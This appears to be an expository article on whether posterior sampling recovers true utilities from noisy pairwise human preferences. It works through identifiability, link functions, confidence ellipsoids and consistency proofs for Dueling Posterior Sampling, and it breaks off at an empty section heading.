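# Whether posterior sampling recovers the true utilities from pairwise human preferences

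## Utilities, comparisons and what it means to recover them

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers how much a person values things from their choices. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which someone sees two options, such as two products, paragraphs of text or recordings of a robot at work, and picks one. Many people can do this reliably even when they could not put a number on either option. But one comparison provides at most one bit of information, and only about that pair.

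Posterior sampling is one way to act on pairwise comparisons. A learning program keeps a probability distribution over the utilities (numbers measuring how much the person values each option) that could explain the choices so far. It draws one set of utilities at random from that distribution and acts as if they were correct. Ideally, the draws settle on the person's actual utilities as comparisons accumulate. Whether they do depends on the comparisons, the assumed model of choice, and what "actual utilities" can mean when all the evidence is comparative.

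### One person, two options

Suppose a person's utilities are 0.4 for coffee, 0.3 for tea and 0 for juice, so they like coffee slightly more than tea and both much more than juice. They will still sometimes choose tea over coffee, because people misjudge and their moods change. Models of choice therefore give the probability of each choice, and most assume that it depends only on the difference between the two utilities. The link function converts that difference into a probability.

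Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask two things of a link function. A larger difference must never lower the chance of choosing the better option, and swapping the two options must swap their probabilities, so that equal utilities give one half. Two link functions recur in this literature. The linear one is

$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(u_A - u_B), \qquad |u_A - u_B| \le \tfrac{1}{2c},$$

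and the logistic one, which defines the Bradley-Terry model, is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(u_A - u_B)/c\right)}.$$

A larger $c$ makes a person's choices more sensitive to differences in utility under the linear link, but noisier under the logistic link, where $c$ is called a "temperature". As the temperature approaches zero, the logistic curve becomes a step and the person always chooses the better option. Under the linear link with $c = 1$, the person above chooses coffee over tea 60% of the time, tea over juice 80% and coffee over juice 90%.

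### From choices to a posterior

When there are many options, a learner cannot estimate the utility of each one separately. Instead, it represents each option by a vector of features $x$ and models utility as linear in them, $u = r^\top x$, where $r$ is an unknown vector of weights. For the three drinks, the features can just be labels: coffee is (1, 0, 0), tea is (0, 1, 0) and juice is (0, 0, 1). Novoseller and colleagues represent a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, by how many times it visits each state-action pair. Each weight is then the reward for one pair, and the utility of a trajectory is the total reward along it.

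What enters the choice probability is the difference vector, $x_i = x_{i2} - x_{i1}$, the features of the second option minus those of the first. Code the person's answer as $y_i = +\tfrac12$ for choosing the second option and $-\tfrac12$ for choosing the first. Under the linear link with $c = 1$, the average answer is exactly $r^\top x_i$, so learning the utilities becomes a linear regression of answers on difference vectors. After $n$ comparisons the design matrix and the estimate are

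$$M_n = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat r_n = M_n^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

The ridge term $\lambda I$ corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero utilities. If the noise in the answers were also Gaussian, Bayes' rule would give a Gaussian posterior with mean $\hat r_n$ and a covariance proportional to $M_n^{-1}$. Real answers are binary, so this posterior is an approximation. Novoseller and colleagues use a widened version, $\mathcal N(\hat r_n, \beta_n^2 M_n^{-1})$. They take the factor $\beta_n$ from a confidence ellipsoid, a region around the estimate that, with a stated probability, contains the true weights at all times. The square $\beta_n^2$ grows at most roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

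If $\lambda = 1$ and the person compares coffee with tea 100 times, the design matrix has eigenvalue 201 along the coffee-minus-tea direction and 1 in the two perpendicular directions. The posterior is narrow in the first direction and no narrower than the prior in the other two. After another 100 comparisons, this time of coffee with juice, the eigenvalues are 301, 101 and 1.

In ordinary posterior sampling, the learner draws one set of utilities from the posterior, takes the best option under that draw and observes how well it did. A comparison needs two options, so the learner makes two independent draws and shows the person the best option under each. Suppose one early draw gives (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) for coffee, tea and juice, and the other gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Tea is best under the first draw and coffee under the second, so the person compares tea with coffee. The probability that a draw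 selects an option equals the posterior probability that the option is best, so juice turns up while its utility is still uncertain, and seldom afterwards.

The drawback, as Wu and Liu (2016) point out in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, is that a good learner ends up comparing the winner with itself, which provides no information. In the notation above, both draws pick the same option and the difference vector is zero. Because the learner finds out less as its choices improve, a separate proof is needed to show that it still gathers enough data to recover the utilities.

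### The constant and the scale

The eigenvalue of 1 that remained after both rounds of comparisons would remain after any number of them, because it belongs to the direction (1, 1, 1), along which all three utilities increase by the same amount. Adding 5 to every utility, for example, doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change any choice probability.

The same holds for trajectories of a fixed length $h$. The visit counts of each trajectory sum to $h$, so the entries of any difference vector sum to zero. The all-ones vector is therefore orthogonal to every difference vector, as Novoseller and colleagues remark, so $M_n \mathbf 1 = \lambda \mathbf 1$ for every $n$. The variance of the widened posterior along that direction is $\beta_n^2/\lambda$, which slowly increases. Draws of the raw weight vector therefore cannot converge, and Novoseller and colleagues claim convergence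 only after projecting the draws onto the directions that affect choice. Failing to recover the all-ones direction does no harm here, because adding a constant $k$ to the reward of every step adds $hk$ to every trajectory. If trajectories varied in length, the constant would favour longer or shorter ones, but comparisons between them could then reveal it.

There can be more than one free constant. If the person compares coffee only with tea, and juice only with water, each pair has its own free constant because no comparison links the two pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that comparisons of language model responses leave one free constant for each connected group of compared responses.

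Comparisons can determine rewards without an unknown additive constant when the reward of one option is fixed by definition. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited logistic comparisons between fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Their fragments include the empty one, whose total reward is zero by definition, so comparing another fragment with it reveals that fragment's total reward. When they allow only complete trajectories from a starting state, the comparisons determine total reward only up to an unknown constant.

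Choices don't determine the scale of the utilities either. In the logistic formula the utilities appear only through $(u_A - u_B)/c$, so doubling every utility and the temperature together changes nothing. Someone with strong preferences who chooses noisily has the same choice probabilities as someone whose preferences are half as strong and whose choices are half as noisy. The linear formula has the same problem because it depends only on the product $c\,(u_A - u_B)$, and Novoseller and colleagues set $c = 1$ by folding it into the rewards. "True utilities" in this literature thus means utilities in units of the person's own noise. Under a Bradley-Terry model with temperature 1, a utility difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, however much satisfaction it represents.

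Fixing the noise level by convention works only if the level is the same for every comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has its own mean utility and Gaussian spread, and proves that comparisons alone do not determine these means and spreads. The paper therefore adds data on single responses, giving the learner the probability that a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Together, these two probabilities determine the response's mean and spread.

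The noise also makes it possible to measure utility differences. If the person always took the better drink, a learner could infer the order coffee, tea, juice but nothing about the gaps. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons leave strictly more ambiguity than logistic ones, because a noisy chooser's error rate carries information about the size of the difference. They add that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. A choice rate of 90% means a utility difference of 0.4 under the linear link used above and 2.20 under the logistic link with temperature 1. A change of units cannot reconcile the two links. Under the logistic link, the rates of 60% and 80% give differences of 0.41 and 1.39, which put coffee 1.80 above juice, but the rate of 90% requires 2.20. No logistic utilities reproduce all three rates, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to this person's choices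 would be misspecified.

### Three senses of recovery

Even with the constant and the unit set aside, "recovering the utilities" can mean several things. In the strongest sense, the learner needs to get every identifiable utility difference right, meaning every difference that some available comparison can give information about. In a weaker sense, it needs to get right only the differences that matter to its future choices. In the weakest sense, it only needs to find the best option.

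Suppose the café has stopped selling juice, though the person can still compare juice with the other drinks. Only the difference between coffee and tea now matters for choosing a drink, but the true utilities are still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.

| Learned utilities (coffee, tea, juice) | All identifiable differences | Coffee minus tea | Best drink on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4, 5.3, 5.0 | right | right | right |
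| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | wrong | right | right |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A learner that gets all identifiable differences right also gets the relevant ones right, provided that the relevant ones are identifiable. This condition can fail, since a learner that only sees tea compared with juice may learn that difference perfectly and still have no idea about coffee. The condition holds in the setting of Novoseller and colleagues, where the learner compares the same behaviours it has to choose among. A learner that gets the relevant differences right also finds the best option, or one of the best if there is a tie. The converse of each implication is false, as the second and third rows of the table show.

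Some identifiable differences in utility have no bearing on choice. For example, a robot may face the same chance of rain whatever it does. A person who compares dry and wet runs reveals how much rain matters, but this cannot change which behaviour is best. Novoseller and colleagues call such directions irrelevant and leave them out of their convergence argument.

When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice can depend on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order. Suppose a vending machine gives coffee or juice with equal odds, and the alternative is a guaranteed cup of tea. Under the true utilities, the machine is worth 0.2 and the tea 0.3. A learner with the utilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0 has the order right, but it values the machine at 0.2 and the tea at 0.1, so it picks the machine. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons are insufficient for computing optimal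 behaviour in environments that involve chance, while most of the other data sources they examine are sufficient. Their general test is to collect all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all of those functions give the same result in that use.

The word "identifiable" is used in more than one sense. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data from it suffice to infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). This is close to the weakest sense above. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that when the person sees everything that happens, logistic comparisons determine the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant. This is enough to determine the optimal policy, even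 though the reward function behind those totals may remain undetermined. Both definitions concern what can be inferred from unlimited data. Whether a particular learner infers it from the data it actually collects is a separate question, called consistency.

### When a draw converges

Both the comparisons and the sampling from the posterior make a draw $\tilde r_n$ random. The draw converges in probability to the true weights $r$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that it lies further than $\varepsilon$ from $r$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Novoseller and colleagues state their result as convergence in distribution, which is equivalent when the limit is a fixed vector.

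For a Gaussian posterior one can split the error into two parts. Along any direction $v$, the expected squared error of a draw, given the data, is

$$\left(v^\top(\hat r_n - r)\right)^2 + \beta_n^2\, v^\top M_n^{-1} v .$$

The first term is the error of the posterior's centre and the second is its width. Both must vanish. If the posterior for coffee minus tea is centred on the true value, 0.1, but its standard deviation stays at 0.2, about 31% of draws will put tea first, however long the learner continues. If the width instead shrinks to zero around −0.05, the draws converge to the wrong value and eventually all put tea first. For correctly modelled linear preferences, both terms vanish when the minimum eigenvalue of the design matrix, taken over the identifiable directions, grows faster than $\beta_n^2$.

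Finding the best option takes less accuracy than recovering the utilities. A draw ranks coffee above tea if its error in the difference between their utilities is smaller than 0.1, and errors in juice's utility hardly matter unless they put juice first. A learner can therefore choose almost perfectly while its draws are still far from the true utilities.

### Where the question came from

The method began as a way of choosing rather than measuring. William Thompson, a researcher in the pathology department at Yale, wanted to use data, "however meagre", to guide action before more could be collected. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) considered two treatments with unknown success rates. He derived the posterior probability that one rate exceeds the other as a finite sum of binomial coefficients, and proposed using that probability to set the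 share of patients for each treatment. According to the statistician Don Berry, interviewed in *Celebrating 70* (2012), Thompson wrote of fixing a fraction of patients and not quite of assigning each one at random. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) dates the method's rediscovery by technology companies to the 2000s. In all these uses each trial yields an absolute result, such as a recovery or a click, so the problem of the missing constant does not arise.

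Comparisons entered this work with the dueling bandits problem, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two options from a set, sees which one wins, and tries to use as few rounds as possible on inferior options. Wu and Liu applied the double draw to this problem, keeping a separate posterior for the win probability of each pair. Their learner doesn't need utilities, so it works even when preferences are circular (coffee over tea, tea over juice, juice over coffee) and there are no utilities to recover.

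*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Self-Sparring. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) traces it to an earlier algorithm, Sparring, which ran a separate learner for each place in the comparison. Self-Sparring instead makes several independent draws from one posterior. Its simplest version counts each option's wins and losses. Sui and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the best option tends to one, which is recovery in the weakest sense. The posterior for each option tends to the probability that it beats the best one: 0.5 for coffee, 0.4 for tea and 0.1 for juice. These limits equal the utilities plus a constant under the linear link, but not under the logistic link, because its curve compresses large differences.

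Counting wins for each option is impractical when the options are trajectories, because there are too many to try individually. The learner has to work out which states and actions earned a preference, so it needs a shared set of utilities underlying all the trajectories. Dueling Posterior Sampling, which Novoseller and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2020 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, applies Self-Sparring's double draw to this setting. In their regret analysis, they argue first that the drawn utilities approach the true rewards, and then that the policies computed from those draws approach the optimal policy. They claim that the utilities converge under the linear link and the widened posterior, with probability $1 - \delta$ for a failure rate $\delta$ chosen in advance.

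## The proof when the comparisons are given

Suppose the list of comparisons is fixed in advance, so that neither the person's answers nor the learner's draws affect which pairs appear. Suppose also that the person answers each comparison independently and that the linear link with $c = 1$ correctly describes their choices. The remaining question is how much data the learner needs, and in which directions, for its draws to converge to the true weights $r$.

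Novoseller and colleagues answer this with their Lemma 5, which requires only that the amount of data in the least-tested direction grow fast enough. The same lemma applies when a learner picks its own comparisons, but one must also prove that its choices supply that data.

### How wide the posterior is

The learner draws from the widened posterior $\mathcal N(\hat r_n, \beta_n^2 M_n^{-1})$, where $M_n$ is the design matrix and $\hat r_n$ the ridge estimate. Novoseller and colleagues set the widening factor to

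$$\beta_n(\delta) = R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(M_n)^{1/2}}{\lambda^{d/2}\,\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\lambda$ is the size of the ridge term, $\delta$ is a failure probability the learner's designer picks, and $S$ is a known upper bound on the length of $r$. Because the constant is free, we can choose $r$ so that its entries sum to zero.

The constant $R$ measures the noise in an answer, $\eta_i = y_i - r^\top x_i$. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that $\mathbb E[e^{\gamma\eta_i}] \le e^{\gamma^2R^2/2}$ for every number $\gamma$. Roughly, large errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Novoseller and colleagues use $R \le 1$, because the noise always lies between −1 and 1. They also quote the rule that zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length $2R$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$. By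 that rule $R = \tfrac12$ is enough, because the two possible values of the noise in any given comparison are exactly 1 apart.

To see how fast $\beta_n$ grows, note that the determinant of $M_n$ is the product of its eigenvalues. Their sum is at most $d\lambda + nL^2$, where $L$ is the greatest length of a difference vector (at most $2h$ for trajectories of $h$ steps). A product with a fixed sum is largest when all the factors are equal, so

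$$\beta_n(\delta) \le R\sqrt{d\log\left(1 + \frac{nL^2}{d\lambda}\right) + 2\log\frac1\delta} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

The factor therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. It grows at that rate if the options come from a finite set and every comparison involves two options with different features. The largest eigenvalue then increases in proportion to $n$ and the others never fall below $\lambda$, so $\beta_n^2$ is at least $R^2\log n$ plus a constant.

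### A bound on the noise at all times

Substituting $y_i = r^\top x_i + \eta_i$ into the ridge formula splits the error of the estimate into two parts:

$$\hat r_n - r = M_n^{-1}W_n - \lambda M_n^{-1} r, \qquad W_n = \sum_{i=1}^n \eta_i x_i .$$

The first part is accumulated noise. The second comes from the ridge term, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

It helps to measure both parts in the norm $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$, which gives an error more weight in directions with more data. In this norm the first part has length $\sqrt{W_n^\top M_n^{-1} W_n}$. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $n$ satisfies

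$$W_n^\top M_n^{-1} W_n \le 2R^2 \log\frac{\det(M_n)^{1/2}}{\lambda^{d/2}\,\delta} .$$

They call the bound self-normalised because the matrix that scales the noise comes from the same difference vectors as the noise sum.

Their proof can be read as an argument about a gambler. Take $R = 1$, fix a vector $\theta$, and consider

$$G_n(\theta) = \exp\left(\theta^\top W_n - \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n(\theta^\top x_i)^2\right).$$

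This is like the wealth of someone who starts with 1 and bets on the noise in the direction $\theta$. Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and the expected wealth never exceeds 1. The best direction to bet on depends on noise that has not happened yet, so the proof spreads the starting money over all directions, using a Gaussian weighting with covariance $I/\lambda$. The expected total is still at most 1, and the integral over $\theta$ works out as

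$$\left(\frac{\lambda^d}{\det M_n}\right)^{1/2}\exp\left(\tfrac12\,W_n^\top M_n^{-1}W_n\right).$$

A non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Rearranging gives the bound for a single $n$.

To cover all $n$ at once, the gambler stops at the first round in which the bound fails, if there is one. The expected wealth at that moment is still at most 1, so the probability that the bound ever fails is at most $\delta$.

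The ridge part of the error is easier. All eigenvalues of $M_n$ are at least $\lambda$, so that part has length at most $\sqrt\lambda\,S$. Adding the two gives the confidence ellipsoid: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat r_n - r\|_{M_n} \le \beta_n(\delta) \quad\text{for all } n .$$

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow "any sequential generation of the covariates", which here means each comparison may depend on earlier answers. Comparisons fixed in advance are a special case.

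### From the ellipsoid to the draw

Lemma 5 extends this bound from the estimate to the draws. A draw from the widened posterior can be written as

$$\tilde r_n = \hat r_n + \beta_n M_n^{-1/2} z_n,$$

where $z_n$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. Its distance from the estimate, in the $M_n$-norm, is exactly $\beta_n\|z_n\|$. The length of $z_n$ has the same distribution in every round, so there is a fixed number $a$ such that $\|z_n\| \le a$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The estimate is within $\beta_n$ of the truth and the draw is within $a\beta_n$ of the estimate, so by the triangle inequality

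$$\|\tilde r_n - r\|_{M_n} \le (a+1)\,\beta_n .$$

To turn this into ordinary distance, let $\mu_n$ be the minimum eigenvalue of $M_n$ over the identifiable directions, and project the draw and the truth onto those directions. The squared $M_n$-norm of any such vector is at least $\mu_n$ times its ordinary squared length. Therefore

$$\|\tilde r_n - r\|^2 \le (a+1)^2\,\frac{\beta_n^2}{\mu_n} .$$

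If $\beta_n^2/\mu_n$ tends to zero, the draws converge to the truth. When the comparisons cover all identifiable directions at a steady rate, $\mu_n$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the error shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

### Three drinks and 101 comparisons

Label coffee, tea and juice A, B and C, with utilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0 as before. Suppose the person compares A with B 100 times and B with C once. Leaving out the ridge term, the difference vectors give the matrix

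$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & -100 & 0\\ -100 & 101 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0, about 1.5 and about 200.5. The zero belongs to the unidentifiable direction (1, 1, 1). The 1.5 belongs to a direction very close to (1, 1, −2), which sets juice against the average of the other two drinks. A comparison of coffee with tea provides no information along (1, 1, −2), so nearly everything the learner knows there comes from one answer.

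If the person instead makes 51 comparisons of A with B and 50 of B with C, the nonzero eigenvalues are 50.5 and 151.5. For a given $\beta_n$, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the smaller eigenvalue. The even split thus makes the error in the weakest direction about 5.8 times smaller for the same number of questions. But the difference between coffee and tea now rests on 51 direct answers instead of 100, so its error is about 1.4 times larger.

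After the even split, the weakest direction is the difference between coffee and juice, the one pair the person never compares directly. Including that pair in the split raises the smaller of the two nonzero eigenvalues further. Each comparison adds 2 to the sum of the eigenvalues, so 101 comparisons give a sum of 202 whichever pairs are compared, and the smaller nonzero eigenvalue cannot exceed 101. Splitting the comparisons 34, 34 and 33 over the three pairs gives nonzero eigenvalues of 100 and 102.

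The table also shows the widened posterior's results on these comparisons for $\lambda = 1$, $R = \tfrac12$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $S = 0.5$, the length of the vector (0.4, 0.3, 0). The last two columns include the ridge term.

| Comparisons A–B, B–C, A–C | Nonzero eigenvalues without ridge | $\beta_n$ | Standard deviation of a draw in the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0 | 1.5 and 200.5 | 2.25 | 1.42 |
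| 51, 50, 0 | 50.5 and 151.5 | 2.43 | 0.34 |
| 34, 34, 33 | 100 and 102 | 2.45 | 0.24 |

The second row improves on the first by a factor of 4.2 here, rather than 5.8, for two reasons. The ridge term adds 1 to both eigenvalues, which raises the one that was 1.5 to 2.5, and $\beta_n$ is slightly larger for the even split.

All three standard deviations are large for a person whose utilities differ by at most 0.4, mostly because of $\beta_n$. The variance of a single answer is at most ¼, so an ordinary Gaussian posterior would use ½ where the widened one uses about 2.4. With comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, the standard deviation for coffee minus tea falls to 0.05, half the true difference, after about 200 comparisons under the ordinary posterior and about 6,900 under the widened one. The extra width protects against errors at every time and for every possible sequence of comparisons,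 which is far more protection than a fixed list requires.

### How fast the weakest direction must grow

Now suppose the person starts with the 100 to 1 split and from then on compares only coffee with tea. Without the ridge term, the smaller nonzero eigenvalue approaches 1.5 while $\beta_n$ keeps growing. After a million more comparisons, the standard deviation of a draw in the weakest direction has risen from 1.42 to 1.78, so the draws have become less accurate about juice.

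The same thing happens whenever $\mu_n$ stays below some constant $K$. The design matrix never shrinks in any direction, so there is a fixed identifiable unit vector $v$ with $v^\top M_n v \le K$ for every $n$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $v^\top M_n^{-1} v$ is at least $1/K$. The variance of a draw along $v$ is therefore at least $\beta_n^2/K$, so the draws never converge.

It isn't enough for $\mu_n$ to grow without limit, either. Suppose the person compares tea with juice in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and coffee with tea in all the other rounds. There are 19 tea–juice comparisons before round one million, and their number grows like the base-2 logarithm of $n$. With $R = \tfrac12$, $\beta_n^2$ grows like a quarter of the natural logarithm of $n$. The ratio of the two tends to a positive constant, so the standard deviation of tea minus juice in the draws tends to about 0.42 instead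 of zero. Since the true difference is 0.3, about 24% of draws still put juice above tea in the limit.

Yet these data are enough to identify the truth. When the comparisons are fixed in advance, one can bound the error of the ridge estimate directly, without the ellipsoid. Along any identifiable direction of length 1, its expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{1}{4\mu_n} + \left(\frac{\lambda S}{\mu_n}\right)^2 .$$

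The first term bounds the variance, since each answer has variance at most ¼, and the second is the squared bias from the ridge term. Both tend to zero if $\mu_n$ tends to infinity, however slowly. In the schedule above, the estimate therefore converges to the true utilities, but the draws keep scattering around it indefinitely. Draws from an ordinary posterior, which has a fixed noise variance in place of $\beta_n^2$, would converge too.

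Draws from the widened posterior cannot converge unless its width vanishes, so $\beta_n^2/\mu_n \to 0$ is necessary as well as sufficient for convergence. Novoseller and colleagues need only sufficiency for their proof. The condition requires $\mu_n$ to grow faster than $\log n$. Comparing tea with juice in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would be enough, since the number of such comparisons grows like $\sqrt n$.

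### One symbol for two failures

In the proof of Lemma 5, Novoseller and colleagues use the same $\delta$ for two different events. The first is that the true weights fall outside the confidence ellipsoid in some round. With $\delta = 0.05$, this happens in at most 5% of histories of answers. The second is that a particular draw lands far from the estimate because $z_n$ is longer than $a$. This can happen anew in every round. With two identifiable directions and $\delta = 0.05$, the cut-off is $a = 2.45$, and $z_n$ is longer than that in about 50 of every 1,000 draws.

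With a fixed cut-off $a$, the argument shows only that 95% of draws eventually lie close to the truth. But $a$ is used only in the analysis and doesn't affect what the learner does, so we can replace the remaining 5% with any smaller share. This raises $a$ to a new constant, and the bound still tends to zero. The share of draws further than any given distance from the truth therefore tends to zero, which is convergence in probability.

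A stronger statement would be that, from some round onwards, no draw falls beyond a given distance. This requires the cut-off $a$ to rise with time, because among enough normal draws some will be extreme. Growth like $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough, and the draws then converge with probability one if $\mu_n$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$.

The ellipsoid's $\delta$ is different because it enters $\beta_n$ and so affects the posterior from which the learner samples. This $\delta$ also qualifies the convergence claim of Novoseller and colleagues, who attribute the whole failure probability to the ellipsoid theorem. The limitation would be odd if it were real, because with $\delta = 0.05$ the learner could fail to find the true utilities in one history out of twenty, even with unlimited, well-spread data.

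Applying the ellipsoid theorem again with other values removes the limitation. Suppose the learner widens its posterior using $\delta = 0.05$, and the analyst applies the theorem with a smaller value $\delta'$, such as 0.001. The estimate $\hat r_n$ is the same either way, because $\delta$ does not appear in its formula. With probability at least 0.999, then,

$$\|\hat r_n - r\|_{M_n} \le \beta_n(\delta') \le \beta_n(\delta) + R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\delta}{\delta'}}\quad\text{for all } n .$$

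The added term does not depend on $n$ and is about 1.4 when $R = \tfrac12$. The squared error of a draw is now at most $(a\beta_n(\delta) + \beta_n(\delta'))^2/\mu_n$, which still tends to zero whenever $\beta_n(\delta)^2/\mu_n$ does.

Convergence therefore has probability at least 0.999. The same reasoning works for every positive $\delta'$, so convergence has probability one. The qualification "with probability $1-\delta$" is unnecessary when the comparisons are given in advance. It is also unnecessary when the learner chooses them, provided that $\mu_n$ grows faster than $\log n$ with probability one.

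At any finite time the choice of $\delta$ still matters, because a smaller value makes the ellipsoid more reliable but the draws more scattered.

### The same condition for least squares

*Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Lai and Wei, 1982) studies the least-squares estimate when each new input may depend on earlier data. It proves that the estimate converges to the truth with probability one if the minimum eigenvalue tends to infinity faster than the logarithm of the maximum eigenvalue. The noise must have mean zero given the past and a bounded moment of order slightly above two. Binary answers always meet the moment condition. For comparisons from a finite set of distinct options, the maximum eigenvalue is proportional to $n$, so the eigenvalue condition becomes $\log n/\mu_n \to 0$, the same condition that the widened draws require.

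The logarithm appears in each result for a different reason. Lai and Wei need it because the inputs may depend on earlier errors. If a learner stops asking about juice after a few unlucky answers make juice look bad, the errors in those answers cannot average out. In the widened posterior, the logarithm is part of the width even if the comparisons were fixed in advance.

When the inputs are fixed, the estimate converges under weaker conditions. In *Strong consistency of least squares estimates in multiple regression*, Lai, Robbins and Wei (1978) had already proved convergence with probability one for independent errors under what they call "minimal assumptions on the design". This is consistent with the direct calculation above, which only requires $\mu_n$ to tend to infinity.

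Lemma 5 adds to these theorems a bound at each finite $n$, though a loose one. For the three drinks, with comparisons spread evenly over the pairs and the constants used in the table, the bound on the distance between a draw and the truth first falls below 0.1 after about 10,500 comparisons.

### Vanishing variance and almost every truth

The Bayesian version of the question has a simpler answer, which uses the theory of martingales. Joseph Doob used this theory in the 1940s to study when posteriors converge. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. Successive posterior means of a fixed unknown quantity have this property, because a learner that expects new data to raise its estimate should already have raised it.

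*On Consistency for the Method of Least Squares Using Martingale Theory* (Sternby, 1976) applied this idea to identifying control systems. In its set-up, each run of the experiment draws the true parameters from the prior and then generates the data. If the prior has finite variance, the posterior mean and variance both converge with probability one.

Sternby then identifies the limit of the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the expected squared distance between the truth and the posterior mean, given the data. In histories where this variance vanishes, the posterior mean converges to the truth, and so do draws from the posterior. This part of the argument doesn't require Gaussian noise or any particular rate of convergence.

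When the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, Sternby also shows that the variance vanishes if and only if $\sum (v^\top x_i)^2$ diverges for every fixed nonzero vector $v$, which for comparisons means every identifiable direction. This condition is equivalent to $\mu_n \to \infty$. If the variance does not vanish, the limit of the estimate equals the truth with probability zero.

The condition allows very sparse data. The tea–juice schedule of rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies it. So does a schedule in which each round number is the square of the previous one (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536), which gives only five tea–juice comparisons in the first million rounds. Sternby makes the equivalent point about control systems, where the input may fade to zero as long as the sum of its squares is infinite.

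His 1977 journal version restricted either how the inputs could depend on earlier outputs or how the estimation could start. Rootzen and Sternby removed those restrictions in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation* (1984).

The general martingale result applies to the exact posterior, which a learner that uses the ridge formula on binary answers does not have. Sternby notes that for any other estimate, one must separately show that its difference from the posterior mean tends to zero. When the comparisons are fixed in advance, one can do this by comparing the ridge estimate's error with that of the exact posterior mean. The exact posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, averaged over the prior, so its error is no larger than the ridge estimate's. The ridge estimate's error tends to zero when $\mu_n \to \infty$, provided that the prior includes only weights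 the linear link allows. The exact posterior variance and the difference between the two estimates then tend to zero too. The widened posterior can still fail, as it does in the schedule of rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, because its width does not follow from Bayes' rule.

The other limitation is that convergence can fail for some true values, as long as the prior gives the whole set of them probability zero. Sternby draws the truth from the prior, so his "almost everywhere" means "for almost every realization for almost every system". Under a Gaussian prior, the set of people who value coffee and tea exactly equally has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for them.

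The direct bound on the ridge estimate fills this gap when the comparisons are fixed in advance, since it holds for every $r$ of length at most $S$. The bound does not apply when the comparisons depend on earlier answers, and $\mu_n \to \infty$ then guarantees convergence only for almost every true $r$. Lai and Wei's stronger condition guarantees convergence for every true $r$, including those with exact ties.

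## The proof when the learner chooses its own comparisons

When a learner picks its own comparisons by posterior sampling, Lemma 5 of Novoseller and colleagues still guarantees convergence if the minimum eigenvalue $\mu_n$ grows faster than $\beta_n^2$. But $\mu_n$ now grows only when the two posterior draws disagree, which happens less often as $\mu_n$ grows.

Existing proofs for posterior sampling with numerical rewards don't solve this problem. They bound regret, which is the total utility lost by not choosing the best option from the start. Novoseller and colleagues explain that these proofs assume the learner gains information about every option that adds to its regret. In a comparison of two trajectories, both add to regret, but the learner gains information only about the difference between them.

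### The algorithm

Dueling Posterior Sampling works in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in episodes of $h$ steps. The learner starts out ignorant of the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. It therefore keeps two posteriors. One is the widened posterior over utilities. The other is a Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair, which combines prior counts with the number of times each next state has followed. Each round has five steps:

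1. Draw one set of dynamics and one set of utilities.
2. Compute the policy with the highest expected total utility under that draw, by working backwards from the last step of the episode (value iteration).
3. Repeat both steps with fresh draws to get a second policy.
4. Run each policy once and ask the person which trajectory they prefer.
5. Update the transition counts and the regression.

In each round the learner observes $2h$ transitions but only one answer, so it usually learns the dynamics much faster than the utilities. The consistency proof follows the same order, showing first that the drawn dynamics converge, then the drawn utilities, then the policies.

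### Visiting every state-action pair

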